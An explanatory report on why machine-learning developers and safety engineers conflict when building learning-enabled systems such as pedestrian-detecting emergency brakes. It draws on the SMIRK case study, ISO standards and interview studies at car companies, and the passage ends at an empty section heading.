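# The expertise gap between machine-learning developers and safety engineers

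## What is a learning-enabled system, and who makes it safe?

A learning-enabled system is a system with at least one component that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Cars, aircraft and medical devices increasingly contain such components. A familiar example is a car that brakes by itself for pedestrians. Since 7 July 2026, the European Union has required every new passenger car and van to have an emergency brake that detects pedestrians and cyclists (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in every coat, posture and light, so one solution is to train a model, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, on pictures of people until it can find people in new pictures.

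Two professions meet in such a brake. Machine-learning (ML) developers select the data and train and tune the model. Safety engineers identify how the whole car could cause harm and show that the remaining risk is tolerable. (AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, use the word "safety" in a different sense.)

A Swedish project has published a complete example of both jobs. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, an emergency braking system designed to avoid hitting pedestrians, which runs only in a driving simulator. They share its code, data and full safety argument. Radar first detects an object ahead. If the car would reach the object in less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a trained model, which classifies the object as a pedestrian or not. If it is a pedestrian and two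 further checks pass, the car brakes at full power.

### The safety engineer's work

Safety work starts with hazards, which are system states that can lead to harm under some conditions, such as a car driving towards a person it has not detected. Hazard analysis is a structured search for these states and their causes, done early enough to change the design. For SMIRK, people from every partner organisation held a workshop and settled on two hazards. The car might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for no reason, which the team called ghost braking.

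Risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability. Car engineers add controllability, meaning the driver's chance of preventing the harm. The SMIRK team rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. They rated ghost braking as somewhat less severe, though possibly fatal, and almost uncontrollable, because the driver cannot counteract it. These ratings apply to the car rather than the model inside it, so the same camera model could carry a different risk in another car. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied the same kind of analysis to cars that do much of the driving themselves. They put late detection in the worst controllability class, since no driver would take over in time.

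No system is free of risk, so somebody has to decide how much is acceptable. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an American expert committee, defines tolerable risk as the level society accepts in a given context. This limit is different for a passenger aircraft than for the same aircraft in military service. A system counts as safe once its risk falls below the limit.

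Engineers use safety integrity levels to rate the safety demands on a subsystem. The general scale runs from 1 to 4. Traffic lights at a junction might need level 1, and electronic flight controls level 4. A higher level requires more redundancy, more rigorous testing and stricter design rules. Carmakers have their own version, the automotive safety integrity level, which they derive from severity, controllability and exposure (how often the car is in the relevant situation).

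Safety requirements come next. SMIRK's main requirement is that the car shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team then turned this into numerical targets for the camera component, which must identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, miss no more than 7% within 50 metres, and produce at most one false alarm per thousand images. The requirements apply only inside the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. SMIRK's domain is limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian.

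To meet the requirements, a safety engineer can demand a better component or design the system so that a bad component does less damage. *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on ML products, illustrates the difference with a gas tank example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it explodes at a higher pressure. A relief valve prevents the explosion even if the walls are thin.

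SMIRK puts a "safety cage" around its camera model to catch unfamiliar objects. A second neural network compresses the part of the image that shows the object and then rebuilds it. The network rebuilds images accurately only when they resemble its training data, so if the error is large, SMIRK treats the object as unfamiliar and the car does not brake for it. SMIRK also applies a short list of common-sense rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground.

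Engineers then verify that the system meets its specification and validate that the specification serves its purpose. They traditionally organize this work using the V-model. Engineers work down the left arm of the V from requirements to system design to individual components. They then work up the right arm, testing the components, the assembled system, and the finished product, each against the matching step on the left. The model is meant to help them find mistakes early, because a mistake in the requirements costs far more to fix once the product exists.

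SMIRK's tests show why engineers need validation as well, since a car can meet its requirement about when to brake and still hit a pedestrian. In 25 simulated encounters with a pedestrian, the car always began braking at the first possible moment, as required, but in two of them it hit the pedestrian. In one of these collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had barely slowed by the time of impact.

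The last product is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. SMIRK's safety case covers only the ML component, on one empty road, and still rests on 34 separate items of evidence and argument. *Safety* notes that developers and evaluators may have to negotiate how much evidence is sufficient, and that evaluators can inadvertently accept the case they are given without asking which hazards are missing.

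### The ML developer's work

For the ML developer, the same project begins with data. SMIRK's model was trained by supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer, called a label. Here the label is a box around the pedestrian, which the simulator drew automatically for 4,928 scenes with people. Another 100 scenes showed cones, cubes and similar objects that the car should not brake for.

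A model can do well on examples from its training and fail on new ones, so developers hold some data back for testing. The SMIRK team split its data by character, using two men and a woman in the development data and keeping a child, a businesswoman and a construction worker for the final verification data. Engineers from a separate company used the verification data for an independent test.

Training means reducing a loss function, a formula that scores how wrong the model is. SMIRK used a standard one, binary cross-entropy. If *y* is 1 when the right answer is "pedestrian" and 0 when it is not, and *p* is the probability that the model assigns to "pedestrian", then

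loss = −[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

When a pedestrian is present, *p* = 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and *p* = 0.1 a loss of about 2.3, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. The training program adjusts the model's 7.5 million parameters step by step to lower the loss. The formula does not include speed, braking distance or injury. The team linked the model to the hazards afterwards, when they chose how confident it must be before its output counts as a pedestrian. They set that threshold at 0.448, which kept false alarms on the development data within the required limit.

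The next step is to test the component on the held-out verification images. The model alone produced false alarms at a rate of 0.21% within 80 metres, twice the limit. Adding the safety cage reduced the rate to 0.015%. However, the cage also rejected real people, which raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. This was still well within the 7% allowance, so the component passed.

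Counting all distances, the cage added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them (over 90%) were images of one character, the construction worker. The car did brake for him each time in the simulated drives, and the overall figure met its target. But whether it is acceptable for most of the extra errors to involve a man who works on the road is a question about harm, and it cannot be answered with a percentage for all pedestrians.

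When results disappoint, ML developers usually change the data or the settings and retrain. SMIRK's model learned to tell people from simple shapes only after the team added pictures of cylinders as examples of "not a pedestrian". *Safety* describes improving accuracy as typically a data scientist's core competency. This work is valuable and makes mistakes rarer, but it doesn't address what the car does after a mistake.

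Even in this small, cooperative team, shared terms caused confusion. The developers counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the model's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. A box around just the upper body could therefore count as a "false positive" (FP) even though a person was there and braking would have been right. Newcomers asked, in the words of Borg and colleagues, "how can a detected pedestrian ever be a FP?" The team spent substantial time on such definitions and eventually reserved "false positive" for the model's errors and "ghost braking" for the car's.

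### When nothing has broken

Safety engineers divide harm from such a car into two kinds. Functional safety covers harm from malfunctions of electrical, electronic and software systems, such as a dead radar unit or a programming error that blocks the brake signal. The car industry's standard for it is ISO 26262. Safety of the intended functionality covers harm from a system that works as designed but meets a situation it cannot handle, and its standard is ISO 21448.

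A car that fails to detect a worker in a reflective jacket may have no defective part. Research by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27%. But the IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) warned that the clothes that make people stand out to drivers may hide them from some of these systems. Tests by the motoring association AAA, summarised in the AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, found that the systems avoided no night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. The effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

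ML makes this second kind of harm matter more. When conventional software gives a wrong output, engineers can usually point to a specification that it violated. A trained model has no written definition of a pedestrian, and it makes some errors while every chip and line of code works correctly. According to the National Academies, even a perfect score on the training data guarantees nothing about new images. It is also hard to say which situations the training data cover, since any two camera images differ in a great many pixels. ISO 21448 therefore calls for engineers to test the dangerous situations they already know and to search for unknown ones until the estimated remainder is small enough.

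The older standards give limited guidance on the model itself. Pavlitska and colleagues observe that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions deep neural networks, the type of model in SMIRK. The newer ISO/PAS 8800 is meant to fill this gap. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a case study of software that estimates a battery's charge, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system and its models, while ISO 26262 still covers the rest. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the ISO/PAS 8800 process as a repeating cycle still grounded in the V-model.

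### How safety engineers decide in practice

Safety practitioners describe their work as more personal than the sequence from hazard to safety case suggests. *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) reports an online survey of safety practitioners that ran from July to September 2017 and received 124 responses, 93 of them complete. Respondents said that when making safety decisions they most valued expert opinion, experience from earlier projects and case reports, and least valued management recommendations.

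Gleirscher and Nyokabi warn that an organisation that relies on a few experts can fail when those experts are wrong, and that conclusions from an old project may not hold in a new one. The second danger seems more serious for learning-enabled systems, because there are fewer old projects to draw on. As the survey would suggest, SMIRK's team adapted most of their requirements from an earlier pedestrian detector and took the 93% target from a worked example in a guidance document, then checked that the target suited their system.

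The survey also found many problems that were not specific to ML. Thirty respondents said their organisation had not clearly defined their role, while 56 said it had. Twenty-four described a safety culture that was unsupportive or misunderstood their work, and 20 described a supportive one. Some complained of being brought in too late to influence the design; one wrote that "we are the last to get the inputs". Just over a third (36%) said economic factors often strongly influence how their projects handle hazards, while about half said this happens rarely or occasionally. The respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through professional groups online, so the percentages are a rough guide to the profession at best. But their complaints are specific, and they predate the use of trained models in most of the respondents' work.

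The National Academies hold that ML and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures. How far do unsafe or stalled projects result from people not understanding each other's work, and how far from other causes, such as commercial pressure, safety engineers having too little authority or being involved too late, or technical problems that nobody yet knows how to solve? The remedy depends on the cause. Joint training and shared documents can help a developer who does not know what a hazard analysis is for, but they will do much less when everyone understands the safety engineer and management still overrules them.

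## Where do the two disciplines' methods and assumptions conflict?

The National Academies committee calls the divide between the two professions its most important finding. It describes differences in methods, standards and culture, and "minimal interaction" between the ML and safety engineering communities. The committee thinks ML researchers appear ready to enter safety-critical fields without carefully examining all the risks. Safety engineers are sceptical of trained models, and some safety standards forbid certain uses of them. The committee's finding is an expert judgement rather than a measurement, and is harder to check than the conflicts of method behind it. It also describes whole research communities, so it may not hold inside a particular company.

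### Specifications and examples

Safety engineers expect a written specification for every component. As they work down the V-model, they check each level of detail against the one above, so they can trace a piece of code back to the hazard it should prevent. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) finds that this tracing fails when a component learns from data, because a training set replaces the specification and no set of pictures shows every pedestrian. Training does not count as a check either, because it makes the model agree with its examples, as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow, but cannot reveal which examples are missing.

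ML developers assume that their data represent the task the model will perform. According to the National Academies, safety then depends on a kind of smoothness, in which a new image that falls between training examples should get an answer that falls between their labels. This fails when a model has learned the wrong thing. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Test pictures from the same source would probably contain the same coincidence, so a high score on them would not reveal the problem. Many projects also reuse data collected for another purpose, which makes it hard to say what conditions the data cover.

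Salay and colleagues doubt that ML developers, or anyone else, could write the missing specification, because people recognise categories such as "pedestrian" partly from examples, and rules capture such categories only in part. ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), mentions a person in a wheelchair, whom any definition based on walking would exclude. A safety engineer who insists on a complete definition rules out every pedestrian detector, including those that would prevent deaths.

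Salay and colleagues propose partial specifications for such functions. For example, if every pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, the software can discard anything taller as a false detection. Engineers can also write precise requirements for the data, and they can still trace a broad requirement such as "identify pedestrians" to a hazard. The National Academies also want designers to state how much data each component needs and how that data must vary.

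### Traceability and retraining

In conventional software, engineers address each risk with one or more safety measures, which they usually design not to interfere with each other so they can test each one separately. ISO/IEC's report explains why this approach fails for a trained model. Suppose developers add pictures of wheelchair users to the training data to reduce one risk. Training adjusts the same parameters the model uses to recognise everyone else, so the new pictures could make it worse at detecting cyclists, for example. Nobody can identify the parameters that fulfil the new requirement or test them separately.

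Retraining causes a related problem. Salay and colleagues note that training on the same data can produce a different model on each run, and that a slightly different training set can produce a network with a very different internal structure. ML developers retrain routinely, much as programmers fix bugs. For a safety engineer, each retraining creates a new component, and the safety evidence for the old one may no longer apply. The two can therefore disagree about whether an update needs a day of checks or a month, even when both are careful.

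Code coverage, the share of a program's code that tests have run, is also much less useful for neural networks. Software testers often track it, but a single image runs practically all the code of a typical neural network, so high coverage indicates almost nothing about how the network will treat the next image. According to ISO/IEC, conventional programs can be tested efficiently because their structure partly matches the structure of the problem they solve, but most trained models lack this match.

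The difficulty is greatest when one network performs the whole task. Some developers have trained a network to turn camera images directly into steering commands, without separate components for detecting lanes or planning a path. Engineers then have no separate component to which they can assign a requirement about lanes. Salay and colleagues recommend that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs, despite their recent successes.

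### Average accuracy and rare cases

Training normally reduces the average loss over all examples. The National Academies warn that this tends to worsen performance on rare cases while improving it on common ones. This matters when rare cases become common, as when a hospital that treats many military veterans adopts an imaging system trained at a university hospital. Safety engineers, by contrast, weigh errors by their consequences, so one rare fatal error can count for more than thousands of harmless ones.

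The National Academies compare two numbers to show how far apart the two fields are. The best image classifier they cite correctly labels 97.0% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard benchmark. They write that a safety-critical system must have an error rate of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. George Pappas, who chaired the committee, makes the same comparison in the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*.

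The two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. The first is a rate of errors per photograph. The Academies give no unit for the second, but engineers normally state such a limit as dangerous failures per hour of operation.

An engineer would need to know much more to convert the first figure into the second. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, and a 3% error rate would mean 3,240 wrong answers an hour. Most of these might be harmless, either because they concern objects far from the car's path or because a correct answer follows a thirtieth of a second later. But a wet road at night may be much harder than a benchmark of ordinary photographs. The 97% also comes from a 2019 paper, so it is a poor guide to current models. The Academies are probably right to conclude that existing ML methods cannot close the gap alone and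 that engineers need additional safeguards, such as radar, although the two percentages do not prove it.

Suppose, for example, that a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car hits the pedestrian only if the detector misses all five frames in a critical moment. If the misses are independent, the chance of this in one encounter is 0.01⁵, or 1 in 10 billion. The car seems extremely safe even though the detector is only 99% accurate.

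Now suppose that 1 encounter in 1,000 involves an unfamiliar kind of pedestrian, perhaps someone in unusual clothing, whom the detector misses in 90% of frames. Then

average miss rate = 0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.9 ≈ 0.0109

chance of five misses = 0.999 × 0.01⁵ + 0.001 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.0006.

Average accuracy falls only from 99% to about 98.9%, but the chance of five misses in a row rises to about 6 in 10,000, almost six million times the earlier figure. The last two rows of the table show what happens if the developers then improve the detector in one of two ways.

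| Detector | Average frame accuracy | Chance of five misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 1% of frames, independently | 99.00% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Also misses unfamiliar pedestrians in 90% of frames | 98.91% | about 6 in 10,000 |
| Same, with misses of ordinary pedestrians halved | 99.41% | about 6 in 10,000 |
| Same as second row, but misses unfamiliar pedestrians in only 50% of frames | 98.95% | about 3 in 100,000 |

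An ML developer who watches average accuracy would overlook the danger, because a drop of 0.09 percentage points looks like noise. The developer would also choose to halve the ordinary misses, which gives the best accuracy in the table but does not reduce the risk. Better detection of unfamiliar pedestrians would cut the risk by a factor of about 19, though it barely changes average accuracy.

A safety engineer could make a different mistake by multiplying the failure probabilities of successive frames. That method is sound for hardware faults that occur independently, but successive frames show the same person in the same coat, so whatever confused the model in the first frame will probably confuse it in the next. If a collision required six missed frames instead of five, the calculated risk would be a hundred times smaller if misses were independent. For the unfamiliar pedestrian, the extra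 frame reduces the risk by only a tenth. In the extreme case, a detector with 99% accuracy could miss every frame in 1 encounter out of 100.

More random testing might not reveal the problem either. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of including no unfamiliar pedestrian. Somebody has to identify the dangerous cases in advance, which is the purpose of hazard analysis, and somebody has to know which of them are likely to confuse a trained model. These numbers are invented, but the errors of SMIRK's safety cage were similarly clustered on the construction worker.

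The National Academies propose dividing the operational design domain into scenarios and setting a separate accuracy target for each. Developers can also train a model with larger penalties for errors in the more dangerous scenarios, but both methods work only for scenarios that somebody has listed.

### Reliable components and safe systems

Reliable components don't guarantee a safe system. Even when every component consistently does what its specification requires, the system can still pose more than a tolerable risk of harm. The National Academies observe that ML research has focused almost entirely on how components perform in isolation. That focus makes it easy to assume that a better detector makes a car safer.

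Salay and colleagues write that drivers may overestimate an assistance system and stop watching the road, and that greater automation can erode the skills they need when they have to take over. A more accurate detector could make both problems worse, since drivers would see it fail less often.

Functional safety has had a similar blind spot. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 defined a hazard as a source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, which excluded harm caused by a driver trusting a correctly working system too much. Salay and colleagues wanted a broader definition, but they also argued that faults in an ML component can only raise its error rate, so engineers can analyse its failures much like those of any other software. The frame example suggests that this is too simple. Its first two detectors have almost the same error rate, but one is millions of times more dangerous because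 its errors cluster.

An unreliable component can be part of a safe system. Engineers can add a second detector with a different model and different training data, or limit the model to actions already known to be safe. Traditional safety engineering tries to remove uncertainty, but the National Academies argue that a car with imperfect sensors should respond to it. If the car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and get a better look. This requires the model's confidence estimates to be accurate, so that predictions made with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time.

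These safeguards may themselves rely on trained models, which make mistakes. For example, a car that should drive only in clear weather may need a trained model to recognise fog and so check whether the car is within its operational design domain.

The Academies' findings don't settle whether safety engineers or ML developers should do most of this work. One finding is that ML components will never be perfect and that system design must allow for it, which is a job for safety engineers. Another is that ML components must be redesigned to maintain verified accuracy throughout their operational domain, which is a job for ML developers. The two are compatible, but a project with a limited budget has to decide which to pay for first.

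### Words with two meanings

Safety engineers and ML developers mean different things by "validation". For a safety engineer, it means checking that the system serves its purpose. In ML, according to ISO/IEC's report, it is a step during training when developers check whether the model has settled enough to stop training. A developer who reports that a model "passed validation" may mean only that training went well, and a safety engineer could record it as evidence that the product is fit for the road.

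The two disciplines also define "robustness" differently. The National Academies define it for ML components as accurate performance under a known range of disturbances to the input. Much research on it concerns tiny, deliberate changes to an image that cause a wrong answer. Safety engineers often use the word for a whole system that keeps working, or stops safely, despite faults, invalid inputs and harsh conditions. A model that resists every known pixel-level attack could still have no protection against mud on the camera lens.

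Even "risk" has meanings besides the safety engineer's. In general management, as ISO/IEC's report points out, it is the effect of uncertainty on objectives and can be positive. In ML theory, it is a model's expected average loss on new data, and a developer who minimises this may not make the rare pedestrian in the example above any safer.

Standards bodies have started to settle such conflicts in their documents. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), takes its AI terms from an existing AI vocabulary, but where those terms clash with safety terms, the safety meaning applies.

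### Where ISO 26262 presupposes hand-written code

The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 recommends 75 software development techniques, and how strongly it recommends each one depends on the automotive safety integrity level. Of these, 34 apply to individual units of software. Salay and colleagues sorted those by whether an engineer could use them on an ML component.

About 40% of the safety-engineering methods did not apply to machine learning. One of these forbids using a variable name for more than one purpose, a rule that helps people read a program but has no counterpart in a trained model. Other methods would need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code step by step. Tests that depend only on inputs and outputs can be used unchanged. So can fault injection, in which engineers deliberately damage a component to test how the system responds. In a neural network,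 they can cut connections or change weights at random.

The most strongly recommended techniques were more likely to carry over, but mainly at the lower integrity levels. The standard was therefore less useful where the danger was greatest. Many of its rules were written for languages such as C and Java and also fit poorly with other established programming styles. Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard specify the purpose of each technique, such as making software easier to understand, and let engineers choose how to achieve it.

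The 40% figure reflects the three researchers' own classification and gives every technique equal weight. It also leaves out two larger obstacles, which are ISO 26262's assumptions that engineers can fully specify each component and that a system consists of small, stable parts that a person can understand one at a time. The rule on variable names would be easy to rewrite, but no rewording would let engineers fully specify what a pedestrian is.

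*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) goes through the software part of the standard requirement by requirement, adapting each one for supervised learning and proposing new ones to fill the gaps. It concludes that the understanding of how to use ML safely "is still in its infancy".

### What TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 change

TR 5469 gives the two professions a way to work out how much of their problem is new. Engineers first classify how a system uses AI. The levels run from A1, where AI can make automated decisions in a safety-related system, to D, where engineers have isolated the AI so that it cannot affect the safety function.

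The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods, and ISO/IEC know of no methods that would sufficiently reduce the risk of Class III technology. One component can contain technology from several classes. For example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network can belong to Class I, while the model more likely belongs to Class II or III. A safety engineer can therefore use familiar methods on part of an ML component, and the two professions can concentrate on the rest.

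For Class II models, TR 5469 links the data to the hazard analysis. The team should check that

- the data include every safety-relevant scenario from the hazard analysis;
- the test data cover all reasonable variations of each dangerous situation;
- there are enough test data, and they are sufficiently diverse;
- the results stay stable across inputs that a person would regard as the same case.

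In the frame example, the first two checks would require separate data on unfamiliar pedestrians if the hazard analysis had identified them. TR 5469 also warns that a metric reduces information and can obscure safety problems, as average accuracy did in this example.

ISO/PAS 8800 applies similar ideas to cars, extending ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI systems. It treats a dataset as something to be engineered, with its own safety analysis, requirements, design, verification, validation and maintenance. It also covers retraining and renewed approval after the car is on the road.

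ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how good a model must be. ISO says AI has too many uses, and changes too quickly, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Each project must therefore build its own assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI parts of the car. The document also does not cover hazard analysis, which belongs to the safety work on the whole vehicle. Somebody must therefore turn a hazard such as "the car misses a pedestrian" into a list of the images the developers need. This takes knowledge from both professions, so the two groups still need to understand each other, even though the new documents give them a shared task.

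The rules are still changing. According to ISO's records, ISO/PAS 8800 has been due for revision since February 2026. In March, ISO registered a proposal for part of a new series on AI safety in road vehicles. A successor to TR 5469 is also being prepared, and the comment period for a draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed in April 2026.

### What better understanding would leave unsolved

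Even if everyone on a project had mastered both fields, they could not write a complete specification of a pedestrian. The National Academies raise the same problem for cars, since nobody knows how to specify formally that an image contains one. The team would, however, agree on what "validation" means, ask for results by scenario and avoid multiplying probabilities that are not independent, none of which requires new technology.

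The team would also struggle to verify a large network. Mathematical methods can prove that a network resists certain small changes to an image, for example when the total change in its pixels stays below a set limit. The Academies found that, as of the end of 2024, these methods covered only narrow kinds of change and did not scale to large, deep networks. TR 5469 states that formal proof can cover portions of the code but hardly a whole AI application. Engineers therefore have to rely on tests.

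A detector for unfamiliar objects would not fully solve the problem. Developers need examples of unfamiliar objects to build one, but they usually want to train the main model on any examples they have, which makes the objects familiar. They can hold some examples back for testing, but the test result is valid only if future surprises resemble those examples, and the Academies point out that nobody can check this before the system is in use.

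These problems are evidence that the conflict between the two professions is more than a misunderstanding. TR 5469 covers AI and functional safety together, so writing it required an understanding of both, yet it offers no method for Class III. People who understand both fields can at least recognise such a problem. They can then stop arguing about who should have written the specification and look for a way around the problem, such as a narrower operational design domain or a second sensor that does not share the camera's weaknesses.

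## What have studies inside car companies found?

Since about 2017, researchers have questioned engineers at carmakers and their suppliers, mostly in Sweden, to find out whether conflicts between the two disciplines' methods lead colleagues to misunderstand each other at work. The engineers described some misunderstandings, but more often they described work that nobody had paid for or questions that nobody in the company could answer, such as how much of the training data should show snow.

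### "Something you can trust"

*Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on six workshops in which people from the Swedish car industry discussed how to show that a neural network in a vehicle is safe. The workshops were part of a project called SMILE, whose partners included Volvo Cars and the truckmaker AB Volvo.

Most of the discussions touched on robustness. Both fields have technical definitions of the word, but participants usually took it to mean "something you can trust", which ML developers can't test for and safety engineers can't write into a requirement.

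The researchers then gave everyone the same simple case, a camera that detects animals on the road. Each image has one of four outcomes, which ML developers set out in a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Detector reports an animal | Detector reports nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Animal present | True positive | False negative: the car may hit the animal |
| No animal present | False positive: the car may brake for nothing and be hit from behind | True negative |

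With this matrix, participants could say that they wanted a robust detector to make few errors of either kind, even at dusk, in rain or with the sun shining into the lens. The matrix also links the ML developer's error counts to two hazards that any safety engineer would recognise. It doesn't establish how many errors of each kind are acceptable, which Borg and colleagues left to future research.

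The workshops also ended with open questions about ISO 26262. Participants did not know whether a neural network would be a single software unit or a larger component under the standard, or how much testing would count as complete coverage. They also asked whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure. If it could, ML developers would have a target to aim for, because the standard sets numerical limits for hardware failures. But the question would be hard even for someone expert in both fields, because those limits suit parts that fail at random, while a detector's errors cluster on particular people and scenes.

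In July and August 2017 the same researchers surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries, 20 of them mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. Eight knew nothing about ML, 25 had a basic awareness of it, and 16 could build something with it, alone or with guidance. None claimed to be an expert. Only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared to verify and validate safety-critical ML.

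In this survey, respondents who knew more about ML gave more weight to the problems that nobody can see how a network reaches its answers (a rank correlation of 0.61) and that there are far too many possible inputs to test (0.54). Borg and colleagues suggest that non-experts find these two problems hard to grasp. If so, safety staff without ML training may underrate the problems that make their usual tests fail. Enthusiasm for ML could explain part of the pattern but probably not all of it, because it should have raised the ratings of all seven problems in the survey, and only these two stood out. Respondents who knew more about ML did also expect it to matter more to their employer. The result rests on fewer than 40 usable answers per problem and on respondents' own estimates of what they know.

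### Instructions nobody could turn into data

*An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn, Knauss and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with ten people, each lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Eight worked at companies that make cars, automated driving systems, telecoms networks, industrial cameras or ML software, and two were academics. The ten included a functional safety manager and a functional safety researcher.

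Some companies had written requirements for training data that were too vague for engineers to act on. One requirement called for images that contain a road, without saying what sort of road. A developer whose team had to collect data in varying weather asked, "What does that mean?" Another wanted to know how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. The functional safety researcher asked whether a good measure of variety existed. Six of the ten raised some version of this problem. It troubled both the developers and the safety specialist, so teaching either of them the other's subject would probably not have solved it.

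The study also covered runtime monitors, programs that check a model's output while the car is driving and react when it looks unreliable. Many rely on the model's confidence score, and the interviews do show a gap in knowledge about these scores. The functional safety manager said, "We say confidence, that's really important. But what can actually go wrong here?" An ML developer might answer that a network can be very confident and wrong, but a developer in the same study was also unsure which score would show that the model had classified an object correctly.

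That developer said the company's network was a black box both because neural networks are opaque by nature and because a supplier refused to share the details. Heyn and colleagues recommend that companies avoid such secrecy, because engineers cannot work out how a model might fail if they cannot look inside it. Supplier secrecy is a contractual problem that better mutual understanding would not solve.

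Another developer objected to how companies used monitors. Because the safety standards fit ML badly, companies often leave the model as it is and rely entirely on the conventional software around it for safety. The developer thought safety should depend on both the model and the software. Monitors also use scarce computing power, and one that double-checks every detection will reject some real objects, as SMIRK's safety cage did.

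A larger study, *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, traced how requirements for a car lose their meaning by the time they reach the data. The researchers held seven interviews, most of them in groups, with 19 people at five companies between December 2021 and April 2022. Of the 19, 17 talked about the difficulty of breaking large requirements down into smaller ones.

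One interviewee said that a systems engineer starts with what the function must do, such as braking for pedestrians, and estimates how accurate the perception software must be. The developers then use that estimate to work out how accurate their data must be. The systems engineer can't specify how precisely to draw a box around a pedestrian, because that depends on how the software works. With so many translations, the interviewee said, "it is easy for things to get lost somewhere". This is the closest example in these studies to a pure expertise gap, because each person needs knowledge that only the next one has.

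Safety standards caused confusion too. One interviewee said that engineers who were not experts in functional safety found it hard to see what ISO 26262 meant for their daily work. Another complained that the standard contained no statistical targets and required a product to be "correct always", although even ordinary electronics doesn't behave like that. But an engineer in Heyn and colleagues' study said that the standard sets an acceptable number of faults per hour for hardware and lacks such figures only for software. If the complaint was meant to include electronics, it was mistaken.

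Another interviewee in Habibullah and colleagues' study expected safety to come from several algorithms and sensors working in parallel, because "it's very unlikely that all of them would miss this pedestrian". That is true only if the algorithms and sensors fail for different reasons. Interviewees also said that backup algorithms should use different methods and, ideally, different training data, so at least some of them knew that parallel systems could fail together.

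Other conflicts described in the interviews had little to do with ML and safety engineers. The biggest clash one interviewee had seen was between control engineers, who want to try things out in a real vehicle, and software developers, who start from data. Another interviewee had asked suppliers of satellite positioning for evidence that their product met a safety integrity level and had never received any. This person understood the safety question but had no power to make the suppliers answer it, and called the result a "leap of faith".

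### The people who draw the boxes

After the requirements are written and before the model is trained, annotators label the images. They are usually neither machine-learning developers nor safety engineers. *RE for AI in Practice* and *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (both Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) cover their work. Both report 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations in Europe, and their lists of participants match, so the two papers are best read as one study.

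An ML expert told the researchers that annotators "sometimes do not understand why they are labelling certain things". The first paper mentions uncertainty about whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Someone who had read the hazard analysis would almost certainly include the worker, since a car can kill a road worker as easily as anyone else. An annotator who has only the labelling guide may reasonably decide that "pedestrian" means a person out walking, and the model then learns that decision. In SMIRK, the safety cage rejected images of a construction worker who was correctly labelled in the data. Here the labels would be wrong, so a test that used the same labels would not reveal the error.

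Better guides would help only partly. One quality expert thought unambiguous instructions were impossible because images are ambiguous, and a data scientist said no guide could be both concise and complete.

Money also explains part of the problem. The data scientist said that annotation pays too little to attract people who know the subject, and that fixing errors caused by tight budgets had cost three times as much as labelling the data properly would have. Interviewees also described a cut that halved the share of labels that a person reviewed, after which errors went unnoticed in the unchecked data. The threefold figure is one person's account, but it suggests that annotators may lack context because nobody pays for the time needed to provide it.

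The second paper sorts the errors into 18 types, from badly drawn boxes to annotators not knowing the purpose of their work. When the researchers showed this list to people in the industry who work with training data, some compared it to an FMEA (failure mode and effects analysis), in which safety engineers list how each part can fail and the effects of each failure.

### Data leakage at one carmaker

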